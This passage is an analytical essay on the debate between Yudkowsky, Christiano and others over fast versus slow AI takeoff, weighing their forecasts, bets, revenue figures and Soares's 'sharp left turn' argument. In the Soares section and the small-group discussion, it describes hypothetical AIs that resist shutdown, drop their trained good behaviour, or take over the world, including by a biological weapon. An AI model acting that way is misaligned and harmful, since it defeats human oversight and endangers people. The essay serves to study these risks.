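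People also disagreed about whether the success of deep learning favoured Hanson or Yudkowsky. Garfinkel thought it favoured Hanson, because it took enormous amounts of data and computing power, which Yudkowsky had expected to matter much less. Gwern thought it favoured Yudkowsky, because one simple, general design had replaced specialised methods in many fields. Both descriptions are accurate, so the answer depends mostly on which feature a person considers more important. Bensinger accepted that Yudkowsky had put too little probability on messy methods that use a lot of computing power, and had therefore overrated self-improvement. But he thought Yudkowsky had lost on this point to people such as Amodei, who had foreseen the success of deep learning, and not to Hanson.

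### The small group in the basement

Christiano's most serious criticism was of Yudkowsky's earlier scenario, in which nine people in a basement take over the world with AI. By 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars and were growing fast, and the scenario looked to Christiano "if anything even more improbable and crazy than it did then". People were now asking whether a company worth $10 trillion could explode in value to $300 trillion, which he thought was a completely different situation.

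Habryka disputed this. He recalled that OpenAI had only about 30 staff when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3, and guessed that the best nine of them could have made 80 percent as much progress. He noted that small software teams often beat much larger ones. Christiano replied that fewer than ten people had probably built each model, but that neither model came close to taking over the world. He said later projects were bigger, and it was quickly becoming less plausible that ten people could catch up. He added that a small team tripling its productivity with AI coding tools would be closer to Hanson's story than Yudkowsky's, because companies were selling those tools to everyone.

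Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about what taking over meant. Habryka didn't expect a $300 trillion company to appear before humanity died out. He imagined an AI killing most people with a cheap biological weapon and then rebuilding the world, which a small project could bring about without first becoming rich. Christiano said the 2008 argument had instead been about an AI so good at research that it soon produced more than everyone else combined.

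Ten months later Davis reported that OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 had about 290 names. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence" and said he had been moving away from his hypothesis for a year or so. He still expected many small groups to be less than a year behind the frontier. He also thought AI coding tools had just reached the point where a well-organised small team might plausibly beat the large companies.

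In June 2022, in a list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano mentioned two of Yudkowsky's predictions that seemed relevant to how science works. Yudkowsky had predicted that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, which they then discovered, and that real AI would probably come from a small group and not a large industry. A later writer said Christiano had called the small-group view a failed prediction. After a reader objected that Christiano had described only the Higgs prediction as incorrect, the writer changed the wording to say that Christiano had offered the small-group view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment. The writer was confident that this was what Christiano meant.

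The reader was right about the sentence. The prediction was about the AI that takes over the world, and no AI has done that. Christiano had written in the May discussion that the prediction "isn't yet settled". The growth of the leading projects makes a basement takeover less likely, but how much less depends on the reason for expecting one. A count of 290 contributors is strong evidence against Yudkowsky if he thought small teams would generally lead the field, but much weaker evidence if he thought only that a missing insight might one day come from anywhere.

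### What an unscored record can show

Old statements are hard to judge a forecaster by because nobody knows how many he made. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 claims at 90 percent confidence will be wrong on about ten, twice as many as Garfinkel's table holds, and an admirer could list many more correct ones. Garfinkel's examples are stronger evidence than this comparison suggests, because they were beliefs that shaped Yudkowsky's career, and nobody has 100 of those. Even so, two clear failures before the age of 23 are a small sample for judging what he said at 42.

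Old statements also lack probabilities, so any verdict on them depends largely on the probabilities that later readers supply. In the replies to Garfinkel, one commenter listed two forecasts from 1999 among Yudkowsky's mistakes. He had called 2020 the most realistic date for superhuman AI and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. The war didn't happen, but another commenter thought the AI date was a good prediction, since they expected such AI in the 2020s and most people in 1999 would have found the idea ridiculous. They guessed that Yudkowsky would have given about 15 percent to 2025–2030, when the smarter sceptics would have said 1 percent. If AI does arrive then, those figures favour Yudkowsky over the sceptics by 15 to one. If he would have said 5 percent, the ratio is only five to one, and nobody can now find out which figure is right.

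The few results that people could score are also weak evidence about his forecasting ability. Readers found a registry showing two bets that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won, but in one of them he had risked 1 to win 20. If he made one bet at even odds and one at 20 to one, and both odds were exactly fair, he would lose both 48 percent of the time. Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the American market hit its low for the year, but that was one good decision and might have been luck.

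By the end of his argument with Habryka about small teams, Christiano thought this kind of discussion was unproductive and mostly proved Jotto999's point that people need to predict something if they want to learn from events. Habryka thought that was fair and said he would see whether he could come up with some good questions. One such question would have been how many people would build the next leading model. Each of them could have written down a range in May 2022, and Davis's count the following spring could have been used to score their answers.

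## Whether a view about the endgame must predict anything earlier

Yudkowsky usually said that he made few forecasts because his view was about the endgame. If that explanation is sound, his critics were asking for predictions he had no reason to have, and his lack of bets is weak evidence about takeoff. The explanation is sound only if someone can have a definite opinion about how takeoff ends without being committed to anything about the years before it.

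### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares stated the MIRI view in a way that makes this question hard to avoid. He guessed that at some point one team will have an AI that generalises so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He thought it probably won't need training in its most impressive skills, just as people reached the moon although natural selection had never selected for rocket engineering. He also expected the good behaviour its developers had trained into it to break down at the same time.

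His reason is that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done, so AIs tend to converge on them, but nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards what its makers want. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and a sex drive, which led them to leave descendants. When those descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't start caring about it for its own sake, and they invented condoms.

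He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in games to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from play, and not to strip-mine the landscape. All of this proves easy, and the staff conclude that they were lucky. At the turn, the AI starts trying to avoid being shut down.

If Soares is right, OpenMind's early success looks the same whether or not disaster is coming. He expected AIs to keep improving on tests of good behaviour before the turn, and said in advance that this wouldn't reassure him. In a footnote he answered the complaint that his view was unfalsifiable. He said he was naming some results that he considered little evidence either way, such as a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions, and was not promising to ignore evidence. He made the list partly so that he could refer back to it when people asked him to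 change his mind. He admitted that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected was already in, and he called this property of his view inconvenient.

Naming those results beforehand was fair, since Soares can't later claim them either. But readers also need to know what would count against him, and Soares gave three answers. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his view. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would certainly do so, but too late to be useful. And he might change his mind if AIs passed certain "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" thresholds of ability without a turn. Only the last is about events that people could observe in time, but he named no threshold. It is therefore unclear, for example, whether the models that reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad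 crossed one.

### What commenters asked for

Several commenters asked for the kind of detail the post lacked. One wanted to know why an AI wouldn't learn to do excellent science before it learned to pursue goals coherently, for instance by resisting shutdown. Soares seemed to treat these as one underlying skill. The commenter pointed out that matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, yet people who learned to generate huge amounts of energy didn't thereby learn to make huge amounts of matter, so the amounts are important as well as the connection. An answer would have been a forecast of the order in which abilities appear, which people could check before the endgame.

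Another asked how much of Soares's pessimism depended on the turn, and how much safer people would be if abilities grew gradually and developers could keep correcting an AI's behaviour as it improved. A third asked whether known cases of sudden learning could test his theory, such as grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its examples abruptly learns the general rule after much more training. Nobody answered these three questions in the thread, though MIRI's staff have written a great deal elsewhere.

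One commenter who did get a reply argued that natural selection involved no effort to align creatures' goals with what it selected for, so its failure to do so shows little about developers who do make that effort. The respondent, evidently Bensinger, who had helped write the post, said that natural selection didn't select for skill at nuclear physics or chess either, yet people are good at both, so something must explain why abilities generalized so much further than goals. The commenter had also asked how alignment would fare if the current ratio of spending on abilities to spending on alignment were reversed. The respondent said this would improve the odds "a ton", and the commenter answered that the question had been how much.

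Other commenters disputed the old evidence. One thought the comparison with evolution supported the opposite conclusion, because humans are among the most successful species by the standard of natural selection, and noble families throughout history deliberately planned to continue their bloodlines. Another pointed out that humanity outcompeted other animals as a species, not through any single person. On that reading, a large population of AIs might overtake people, but one AI wouldn't get ahead of all the others. These objections weaken Soares's footnote in particular, because he can say that most of the warning has already arrived only if people can agree on what it was a warning of, and these commenters disagreed about that.

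A later reviewer of the post tried to describe the turn as part of ordinary training. At first a network may be a loose collection of tricks that together roughly pursue some goal. Training then favours whichever parts plan best, and the network reorganises around them, perhaps as abruptly as in grokking. Training rewards the new planner for performing well, but not for keeping the old collection's goals. The reviewer hadn't worked on the problem and didn't claim to understand it well. But researchers could look for this process in small networks today, so a theory of the turn can predict something earlier. Somebody has to derive those predictions, and Soares left most of that work to others.

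### Christiano's calculation

In 2023 Christiano tried to derive a consequence of the fast view himself. He wrote that most people in these debates agree that growth will eventually become explosive, but disagree about how large AI's effect on the economy will be before then. One way to measure that effect is by how much money AI earns. On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time they can double world output annually. On the fast view they will earn less, but he didn't know how much less, so he used a range from $10 million a year, roughly "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, just short of the slow view.

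Christiano supposed that, on the fast view, takeoff is equally likely to begin in each of the six tenfold steps in AI revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. He guessed that large general models would earn around $1 billion in 2023, which meant that two of the six steps had passed without a takeoff. The probability of this was two thirds on the fast view and one on the slow view, in which revenue must pass through every step. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5 in favour of slow takeoff, or a little over half a bit of evidence. At $100 billion, four steps would have passed and the ratio would be three to one.

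Christiano expected the objection that, on this reckoning, nothing could ever favour fast takeoff. He answered with two imaginary forecasters. Alice thinks the world will end at one particular time, and Bob thinks it could end at any moment up to then. Each quiet day counts slightly against Bob, simply because of what he believes. I think this answer is right, and the even spread shows why the arrangement isn't rigged. A believer in fast takeoff who accepts the even spread expects a one in three chance that takeoff will begin before AI earns $1 billion, which would prove him right and Christiano wrong. If it doesn't, he loses half a bit. But if he won, hardly anyone could make use of the result by then, as Christiano had conceded in 2021.

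Another commenter restated the argument as saying that Yudkowsky thought AGI might have arrived by now, and it hasn't. That was close, but Christiano was measuring progress in dollars rather than years, and he didn't know whether Yudkowsky's timelines were shorter than his own. The ratio would be the same whether AI reached $1 billion in 2023 or in 2035. The commenter also noted that reaching $1 billion without a takeoff favours people who think AGI is impossible as much as it favours Christiano, since they also expected no takeoff before that point.

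### The half-life of tritium

Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher speaking for himself and not for MIRI, thought fast takeoff was likely. He meant that less than two years would pass between people widely knowing how AGI algorithms basically work and AI transforming everything. But he thought that large language models were not an early form of AGI, and that no early form existed yet. In his view, Christiano had picked a kind of software that Byrnes's theory isn't about, observed that the theory places no limit on its revenue, and then treated the lack of a limit as a prediction spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion. Byrnes said this was not his prediction.

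To show what was wrong with the step, Byrnes compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which makes no prediction about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to say that the law implicitly predicts a half-life somewhere between a femtosecond and the age of the universe, with every factor of ten equally likely, and then to count the actual value of about 12 years against the law. A physicist who wants the half-life uses other things she knows about nuclei. Byrnes would likewise forecast the revenue of language models from what they do and how large the relevant markets are, without using his belief in fast takeoff.

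This is a good reply to the argument that assumes an even spread. A person with no opinion on a question has not spread his probability evenly over the answers, and someone else can't create evidence against him by doing so on his behalf.

Christiano answered that a view about takeoff speed, unlike the energy law, does imply something about earlier events. If AI systems short of AGI transformed the world before anybody built AGI, that would be a slow takeoff, and AGI would no longer be what matters most for reducing the danger. So anybody who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that weaker systems won't have that much impact. That prediction may rule out only impacts at the very top of the range, between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year, but it must rule out some. Byrnes replied "Fair enough!" and agreed that he expected no AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution unless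 it was importantly different from the language models of the time.

The physics supports Christiano here, since conservation of energy does rule out some half-lives. A free proton can't decay into a neutron, because the neutron is heavier and nothing supplies the extra energy. The law determines which decays are impossible, but not whether a possible one takes 12 years or 12 seconds. Similarly, a claim about takeoff excludes an extreme but is otherwise compatible with almost any amount of revenue.

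Christiano and Byrnes also meant different things by "fast takeoff", which explains some of their disagreement. If language models doubled world output between 2030 and 2034, and in 2035 somebody published the AGI algorithm and everything changed within a year, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition, because a four-year doubling came first, but fast by Byrnes's. Byrnes's definition concerns only the period after the discovery, so he can consistently make no prediction about earlier revenue. Christiano's compares the endgame with what came before it, so anyone who uses it to predict takeoff speed must also make a claim about the earlier period.

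### Where the limit falls

After Byrnes agreed that there was a limit, Christiano asked where he would put it. Byrnes suggested that AI short of AGI might level off at about the importance of the internet, the car or the printing press, which would be enormous by ordinary standards but would hardly change how to prepare for AGI. Christiano said this was fine, but asked for a probability distribution over the level. He wondered what principle would make $1 trillion a year possible and $10 trillion impossible.

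Byrnes thought the low end, at any rate, was easy. The translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s. It would always have been unreasonable to expect AI without AGI to stay below $1 billion for ever. Passing $1 billion was therefore something both sides had predicted, and only the prediction of $100 trillion was controversial. (He admitted that he was guessing at what had seemed obvious to people in the past without checking what they said.)

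The table shows how much this matters. Each column takes a different range of AI revenue and assumes that, on the fast view, takeoff is equally likely to come in each factor of ten within that range. The entries give the likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff when revenue reaches each level without a takeoff.

| AI revenue a year | Spread from $10 million to $10 trillion | Spread from $1 billion to $10 trillion | All between $1 trillion and $10 trillion |
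|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| $10 trillion | Fast view excluded | Fast view excluded | Fast view excluded |

Byrnes's translation argument removes the entire update that Christiano claimed for 2023, but it only delays the later ones. By $100 billion, the ratio is two to one instead of three to one. To avoid any update until $1 trillion, someone would need a reason to put all the probability into the last column. Christiano was willing to extend the range to about $100 trillion, the level at which he thought the slow view would strictly have won, and this would make every ratio a bit smaller. For example, on the even spread from $10 million, the ratio at $1 billion would be 1.4 instead of 1.5.

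Another commenter suggested a possible reason for the last column. Perhaps there are two kinds of thinking, only one of which can grow into general intelligence. Someone who believes this will look at what AIs can do to judge how far the weaker kind can go. The model doesn't predict how much money the weaker kind can make, so profitable language models can surprise this person without changing their belief in the division. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had responded this way, becoming less certain how much the weaker kind could earn while remaining as sure as before that the division exists.

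Christiano replied that he had seen only vague descriptions of this division and wanted to know which tasks language models can't do. That seems to me the right request. If the theory is about kinds of thinking, its proponents can reasonably decline to forecast revenue, but they need to make near-term forecasts about specific tasks. Christiano said that if AI became more useful every year, he would grow more sceptical of any fundamental division, even if someone could say of each new achievement that it wasn't real strong cognition. He thought people could go on saying that until the end if they were "shameless enough".

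Byrnes spent some time that week trying to work out where he expected language models to level off, and kept most of the details to himself. In outline, he thought they were very good at recombining existing ideas but poor at inventing new concepts, or noticing and repairing contradictions in their own beliefs, in a way that would let them build on the results indefinitely. He expected that systems that could do so would come later and take off quickly, perhaps within a couple of years of people learning how to build them. Until then, he expected language models and systems built on them mostly to assist smart people, not replace them. He added that he "could totally be wrong".

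That is a testable forecast about the years before the endgame, and it follows from his reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics that people had failed to settle, which is hard to describe as mostly assisting, and anyone who held Byrnes's view in 2023 should count that as evidence against the levelling off. His view does allow for some of this progress, because he expected future systems to combine language models with other components and to be more capable than the models alone, though he didn't say which components would count.

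### How much evidence it was

Byrnes also objected that Christiano might be counting the same evidence twice. He said that anyone surprised by language models ought to change their mind, but that after doing so they would learn nothing more from the revenue. He called a billion dollars "a drop in the bucket" beside the trillion-dollar computing industry, and was mainly surprised that the figure was so low. Christiano cared about the number because he thought it roughly measured how general the systems were and how much work they could automate. It hadn't been obvious to him beforehand that training a network to imitate people would produce something that could handle customer support or help a programmer.

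Christiano thought that those abilities, together with the growth in revenue and investment, were evidence of more than four to one that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world. If it was going to, something like this had to happen first. If it wasn't, he gave this a 25 percent chance, which he considered generous. His probability for the claim had risen from 25 to 50 percent, slightly less than his own figures justified, since a ratio of exactly four would have raised it to 57 percent. The claim also differs slightly from the claim that takeoff will be slow, because deep learning could in principle transform the world abruptly. The evidence about takeoff speed is therefore weaker than four to one.

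The commenter who had described the two kinds of thinking accepted the factor of four but asked why it mattered so much, since it comes to about two bits of evidence. Yudkowsky could say that he had taken this evidence into account and still thought fast takeoff the most likely outcome. Christiano might reasonably call Yudkowsky's starting point overconfident, but couldn't accuse him of failing to update from it.

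Evidence of four to one against fast takeoff makes little difference only to someone who was already almost certain of it. Someone who was 99.9 percent sure would still be 99.6 percent sure, but someone who started at 90 percent would drop to 69 percent, and someone who started at 50 percent would drop to 20. This raises the question of how the first person became so certain. Christiano said that in messy subjects, a factor of two is about as much evidence as one normally gets between realistic views. He noted that Yudkowsky himself had been scornful of people who gave only a 50 percent chance to governments handling covid as badly as they did, though even a perfectly confident prediction would have beaten theirs by only a factor of two. Ten factors of two take 99.9 percent down to 50, so a couple of them every few years should matter to anyone.

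Christiano said he didn't mind if people still found fast takeoff more plausible. He objected that they didn't state the view in a way that let others learn from events, and didn't acknowledge the evidence when it came. As far as he could tell, the view amounted in practice to "anything goes" until right at the end.

### When silence is fair

Byrnes could reasonably make no prediction about revenue because his claim was narrow. He defined his fast takeoff by what happens after a discovery, and he didn't cite recent events as evidence for it. A third commenter defended this position more generally, arguing that AGI is like a phase change and that the speed of what follows can't be observed in the phase before.

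People rarely want a theory of takeoff for its own sake. Byrnes asked in the thread why anyone cares whether takeoff is slow, and gave two reasons. A slow takeoff would produce smaller failures first, from which people could learn how to prevent the big one, and it would change the world so much before AGI that the most useful work today might be quite different. Anyone who advises people on what to work on now because they expect a fast takeoff is therefore predicting that neither will happen in the years before the endgame. Byrnes could make that prediction and still accept that language models might become as important as the internet, because he thought that even language models that important would have neither effect.

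Soares relies on it more heavily. When he complained that almost nobody was working on the central problem, he was assuming that methods which work on weaker AIs will mostly fail on stronger ones. He can't be expected to show this in advance for the final turn, but he could have said whether he expected smaller versions of it, such as a model that loses some of its trained good behaviour as it becomes much more capable, or explained why there should be none.

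Of the three, Yudkowsky has the weakest case for declining to predict anything earlier. In 2021 he accepted Christiano's own test and rested his argument on fast takeoff, which committed him to an upper limit on what earlier AI would do. He explained this limit by saying that regulation and sluggishness would keep most of AI's abilities out of the economy until it was too late. That explanation applies well below $10 trillion. If AI revenue climbs steeply while regulation stays much the same, the obstacle is weaker than he thought, and he can't reply that his theory was never about revenue. He could still say that he always expected revenue in the billions and that the obstacle would become serious only at some higher level, but he had not said what level.

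## How each side reads the record now

The published transcripts did not end the argument about whether Yudkowsky had been willing to bet. In December 2023, *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?* (Bird Concept, 2023) asked readers what they thought of the site. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts there as TurnTrout, complained that people rarely bet or gave numbers on existential risk from AI. He wrote that his own attempt to agree a bet with Soares had failed, and that Christiano's attempts with Yudkowsky had gone "nowhere, or barely anywhere", producing only a bet about the Olympiad that he considered random, weak and unrelated. He said that Christiano's readiness to bet had made him take Christiano a lot more seriously.

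Someone, evidently Bensinger, replied that this did not seem like an honest summary. He argued that physicists could tell that people would one day send a probe to the Moon long before they could predict when, or what rockets would do in five years. Yudkowsky claimed that kind of knowledge about AI, whereas Christiano also claimed to know that progress along the way would be smooth and would get smoother as more money arrived. Bensinger therefore thought Christiano should write down a long list of forecasts, and Yudkowsky would bet weakly against the whole list without having a rival forecast for any item. He said Yudkowsky had proposed this repeatedly and Christiano hadn't done much of it. Yudkowsky had also spent many hours looking for bets, and the two had made some, although he would rather have discussed the reasons behind their views.

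Turner was not persuaded. He asked for a concrete bet that Yudkowsky had made, or had offered and Christiano had declined, with the probabilities and conditions. He thought that under the proposed list only Christiano would risk being proved wrong, while Yudkowsky judged him by a private standard. He would have thought more highly of a formal proposal with rules for settling each question and a Brier score for both men. (A Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Yudkowsky's 16 percent on the Olympiad gold gives a score of 0.71, and Christiano's 8 percent gives 0.85.) Turner gave no credit for the hours spent, because he thought a community that rewards the appearance of effort will attract people who only appear to try.

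### What the transcripts support

Turner's version is too strong if it means that Yudkowsky refused outright. Yudkowsky agreed in principle to Cotra's plan for a set of performance tests and accepted Christiano's definition of slow takeoff as something to argue about. He also gave percentages for the Riemann hypothesis and a minimum probability for the Olympiad. Bensinger is also right about the time, since the conversations continued on and off from mid-September to late November 2021.

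The claim that Yudkowsky and Christiano made more than one bet is harder to support. They recorded probabilities for the same event only once, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their percentages for the Riemann hypothesis were for slightly different events.

The list of forecasts is the most interesting part of Bensinger's defence, but the record on it is mixed. Yudkowsky urged Christiano to publish bold predictions. But when Cotra proposed a plan, which was the nearest thing to a portfolio, he responded by describing how it would fail. He also took no position against Christiano's scattered forecasts as a group.

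Yudkowsky could have done so with a single number, the share of Christiano's forecasts he expected to come true. Suppose Christiano publishes 20 forecasts and gives each an 80 percent chance, so he expects 16 to come true. Yudkowsky has no opinion on any one of them, but he thinks the world is choppier than Christiano does and expects only 65 percent, or 13, to come true. If the forecasts are independent, 16 correct would favour Christiano by about three to one, and 13 would favour Yudkowsky by about 3.4 to one. Bensinger's account explains why Yudkowsky had no rival forecast for each question, but not why he never gave the one number the arrangement needed from him.

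The search for bets also drew criticism of Christiano. One reader of the September 2021 debate complained that Christiano had made almost no arguments, while Yudkowsky had made lots. Christiano had spent the conversation finding out what each of them believed, to arrive at a bet, and had said little about why he believed it. The reader thought people who already agreed with Christiano would feel confirmed and learn little.

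### Expecting things to look fine

Oliver Habryka also answered Turner in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, saying he would be happy to try to write some bets but that the subject made them hard. He said it felt a bit like being asked for forecasts about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, before it collapsed in 2022. "I expect it to look great, until it explodes", he wrote. He thought developers' efforts would tend to hide problems, and considered this a core part of the argument that AI is hard to make safe.

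Turner replied that a theory compatible with anything happening before the explosion loses credibility relative to any theory that makes more specific predictions that prove correct. Habryka agreed with the principle but thought that his own short-term predictions would probably match Turner's, so both would earn the same credit. He expected the evidence that could distinguish their views to come later, by which time there was a decent chance that everyone would be dead. If people were still alive in 20 or 30 years, he would count that against himself. Turner denied that their predictions matched. He said that he used the same model for AI risk as for his everyday research, that it made many detailed predictions, and that his estimate of how hard alignment would be changed from week to week because of them.

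The comparison with FTX helps Habryka less than it seems to. FTX looked fine to customers, but its accounts had a shortfall, and anyone who suspected fraud could have bet on what an honest auditor would find. Similarly, someone who expects AI to look great from outside could still forecast what researchers will find when they closely examine a model that behaves well.

Another commenter, who held a theory like Habryka's, admitted that its lack of early predictions was a problem. But he thought that demands for immediate, well-defined bets worked like social attacks, because a person loses by accepting the challenge and looks bad by declining it. That fairly describes how the demand feels, but it is a weaker excuse because people on his side also claimed that past events supported them.

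The same thread contained a similar dispute about GPT-4, which usually does what its users mean. Several commenters thought that MIRI and its allies had expected this to be very hard at that level of ability and should admit they had been wrong. Others replied that MIRI's worry had always been about superintelligence. In this case, a MIRI paper had warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. This warning covered behaviour as well as understanding, and GPT-4 mostly behaved as intended. But the paper gave no probability for how a model of GPT-4's ability would behave, so readers could only argue about what MIRI had expected.

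### The case that events favour Yudkowsky

By 2026 the argument had shifted to the economy. Max H, a LessWrong writer, applied the prediction-market traders' saying "nothing ever happens" to everything before superintelligence. Chip, energy and technology stocks had soared. But anyone could now buy coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code at a reasonable price, and he thought someone shown one in 2021 would be surprised by how little difference it had made. He counted this as a win for Yudkowsky's picture over Christiano's, because it made it more plausible that life would feel normal for most people until a very sudden change.

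Many safety researchers plan to learn from weaker AIs and then have them do much of the critical safety work, and they expect the world to have already changed in useful ways by then. Max H thought that slightly more controllable models would not change the situation much before superintelligence, just as capable office assistants had not automated most office work. He therefore recommended planning for a takeoff in which many things look much as they do today.

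Max H also argued from the Olympiad forecast, which Yudkowsky's side won. He thought that if people in 2021 had known this, and had known that the winning models would be general and widely available, they would all have expected to know by now whether a four-year doubling of world output was coming before a one-year doubling. It is still unclear, and he thought this would itself have surprised people in 2021.

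This argument relies on a guess about what other people would have said, which is risky, but in Christiano's case we can check it against a forecast. In September 2021 he gave a one in three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before world growth had held at 7 percent a year. So he took seriously a world in which AI did astonishing mathematics and the economy changed little. The present situation is more likely under Yudkowsky's figures than under Christiano's, but by a factor of about two at most.

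How much one can learn about takeoff from low growth depends on when one expects takeoff to finish. In another 2026 exchange, one person pointed out that there had been no detectable effect on world output, so takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't begun and there was little to learn yet. A second person thought it had begun, because AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics. The first replied that Christiano had expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world that merely powerful AI had already transformed, and the world was clearly not transformed. So anyone who thinks takeoff is under way, or only a year or two away, ought to call it fast.

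Some arithmetic supports the reply. If world output is to double in a single year starting in 2030, a slow takeoff requires it to have already doubled between 2026 and 2030, which takes growth of about 19 percent a year. If growth is 3 percent in the first of those four years, it must average 25 percent over the other three. If it is 3 percent in each of the first two, it must average 37 percent over the last two. Each ordinary year makes a slow takeoff by 2030 much less likely but has almost no bearing on one in the 2040s. Current growth should therefore be substantial evidence for Yudkowsky's view to people who expect powerful AI soon, but should hardly change the minds of those who expect it late.

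### Habryka's offer

In a discussion that seems to date from late 2024, Habryka wrote that he would take a 2:1 bet that the central predictions of Christiano's essay, including the four-year doubling, would turn out false, if somebody could define the terms well. He thought that scaling was running well ahead of the economic value AI produced, and that automated research would widen the gap. The smoothness of progress so far had mildly surprised him, but he didn't think the old debate had been about that, and he couldn't think of anyone who had made strong predictions on it. He wrote that the people who predicted sudden progress had always expected it once AI became good enough to do AI research and improve itself.

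If Habryka was offering to risk two dollars to win one, he put the chance of a slow takeoff at no more than a third. Christiano had put it at about 70 percent in 2021. On those figures, either result would favour one of them by a little over two to one. That is about as strong as the evidence from the Olympiad gold, and it would bear directly on the question they disagreed about. Habryka recognised the usual obstacle, that if he was right, the world might not last long enough for anyone to pay him.

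Habryka's opponent in that discussion argued that AI already did some AI research by helping to design chips, writing a share of the code and producing training data. Habryka agreed that a tiny bit of this was happening. Another person couldn't imagine a magic threshold between an AI that does 99.99 percent of a researcher's work and one that does all of it, and guessed that the figure for his own work was already closer to 20 percent than to 1. Habryka replied that it was a matter of degree. He would be surprised, though not very surprised, if the world economy doubled at all before growth became far faster, which he thought would probably happen because people had dropped out of the process.

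That position commits him to more than "anything goes" until the end, because it rules out a long stretch of rapid growth with people still involved. But his mild surprise at smooth progress implies that he expected it to be somewhat less smooth, so he should give gradualists a little credit.

### The case that events favour Christiano

In 2023, a commenter on Christiano's post about AI revenue gave the opposite reading. The commenter, who placed himself between Christiano and Yudkowsky, wrote that MIRI had once stressed an AI that would sneak up on people before narrower systems had changed the world very much. He thought that Christiano had correctly predicted a noticeable change first, and that Yudkowsky had moved towards Christiano's view without acknowledging it. Three years later, when the AI industry was much richer, Max H concluded that hardly anything had changed. Both were judging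 whether AI had had a large effect on the world, but neither had said beforehand what would count as large.

Under Max H's post, one commenter thought that "nothing ever happens" fit gradualism better. The phrase advises trusting existing trends, the commenter said, and Yudkowsky predicts a dramatic break from them. Another objected that existing trends lead to something extremely dramatic within about a decade. Max H answered that Christiano also expects a dramatic end, and that the dispute is about how smooth and widely shared the approach to it will be.

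In the most useful reply, the writer estimated that AI companies' revenue was about 0.4 percent of American output, or roughly $125 billion a year, and thought that share would grow much larger before AI became very capable. Revenue had been tripling every year. He guessed that Christiano, if given measures of the models' abilities, would have forecast slightly too much revenue, and that Yudkowsky's view implied significantly less than the companies earned.

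The commenter also believed that Christiano had expected AI to bring in more than $10 trillion a year before any AI could easily take over the world, and had since lowered that expectation. This fits Christiano's 2023 description of the slow view. The commenter himself thought $10 trillion was unlikely but still plausible, and more than $1 trillion was likely. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one step, he considered this closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's.

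If revenue reaches $1 trillion before AI can take over, Christiano's figure of $10 trillion is ten times too high. Yudkowsky was further off only if he expected less than $100 billion. He probably did, since he thought regulation and sluggishness would keep most of AI's abilities out of the economy. But he never gave a figure, so the commenter had to supply one.

Measuring errors in factors of ten is sensible for something that multiplies every year, since at a tripling rate each factor of ten is only about two years' growth. But Christiano cared about takeoff speed because the world would visibly change and give people time to react, and AI's share of the economy is more relevant to that. World output is around $120 trillion, so $10 trillion would be about 8 percent of it and $1 trillion less than 1 percent. A $1 trillion AI industry would be enormous, but most people could still go about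 their lives much as before. Max H could therefore accept the commenter's forecast and still believe that Yudkowsky had described the approach to the end better.

### Revenue, growth and the speed of research

The figures that both sides cite are now fairly clear.

| Measure | Latest figure | What Christiano's view implied | What Yudkowsky's view implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $100 billion by July 2026, by Benjamin Todd's count | Rapid growth into the trillions before AI can take over | Far less than AI's abilities would suggest, with no figure given |
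| World economic growth | About 3 percent a year | A doubling in four years, at about 19 percent a year, before any doubling in one | Ordinary growth until very near the end |
| Speed of AI progress at Anthropic | About twice the speed of March 2024 to October 2025 | Faster progress as AI does more of the research, in stages | Possibly a sudden jump once AI can improve itself, with no earlier figure |

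Revenue is Christiano's best result. In 2023 he guessed that large general models would earn about $1 billion that year and perhaps $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. By July 2026 the two leading companies had reached $100 billion. By his 2023 calculation, passing that level without a fast takeoff is three-to-one evidence in his favour, though it is weaker against someone who rejects the even spread of probability he assumed.

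The growth of individual products is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's explanation. Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Anthropic's total had been growing about tenfold a year. Companies that buy software tools faced little of the regulation and sluggishness that Yudkowsky had expected to hold earnings back.

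The same growth creates a difficulty for Christiano. The commenter who defended him thought that the whole industry might soon grow tenfold a year instead of threefold, if Anthropic came to dominate the total. Suppose that two companies each earn $10 billion a year, and that one triples its revenue every year while the other grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 6.5 times in the first year, to $130 billion, and 8.4 times in the second, to $1,090 billion. The combined growth rate approaches tenfold as the faster company's share of the total rises.

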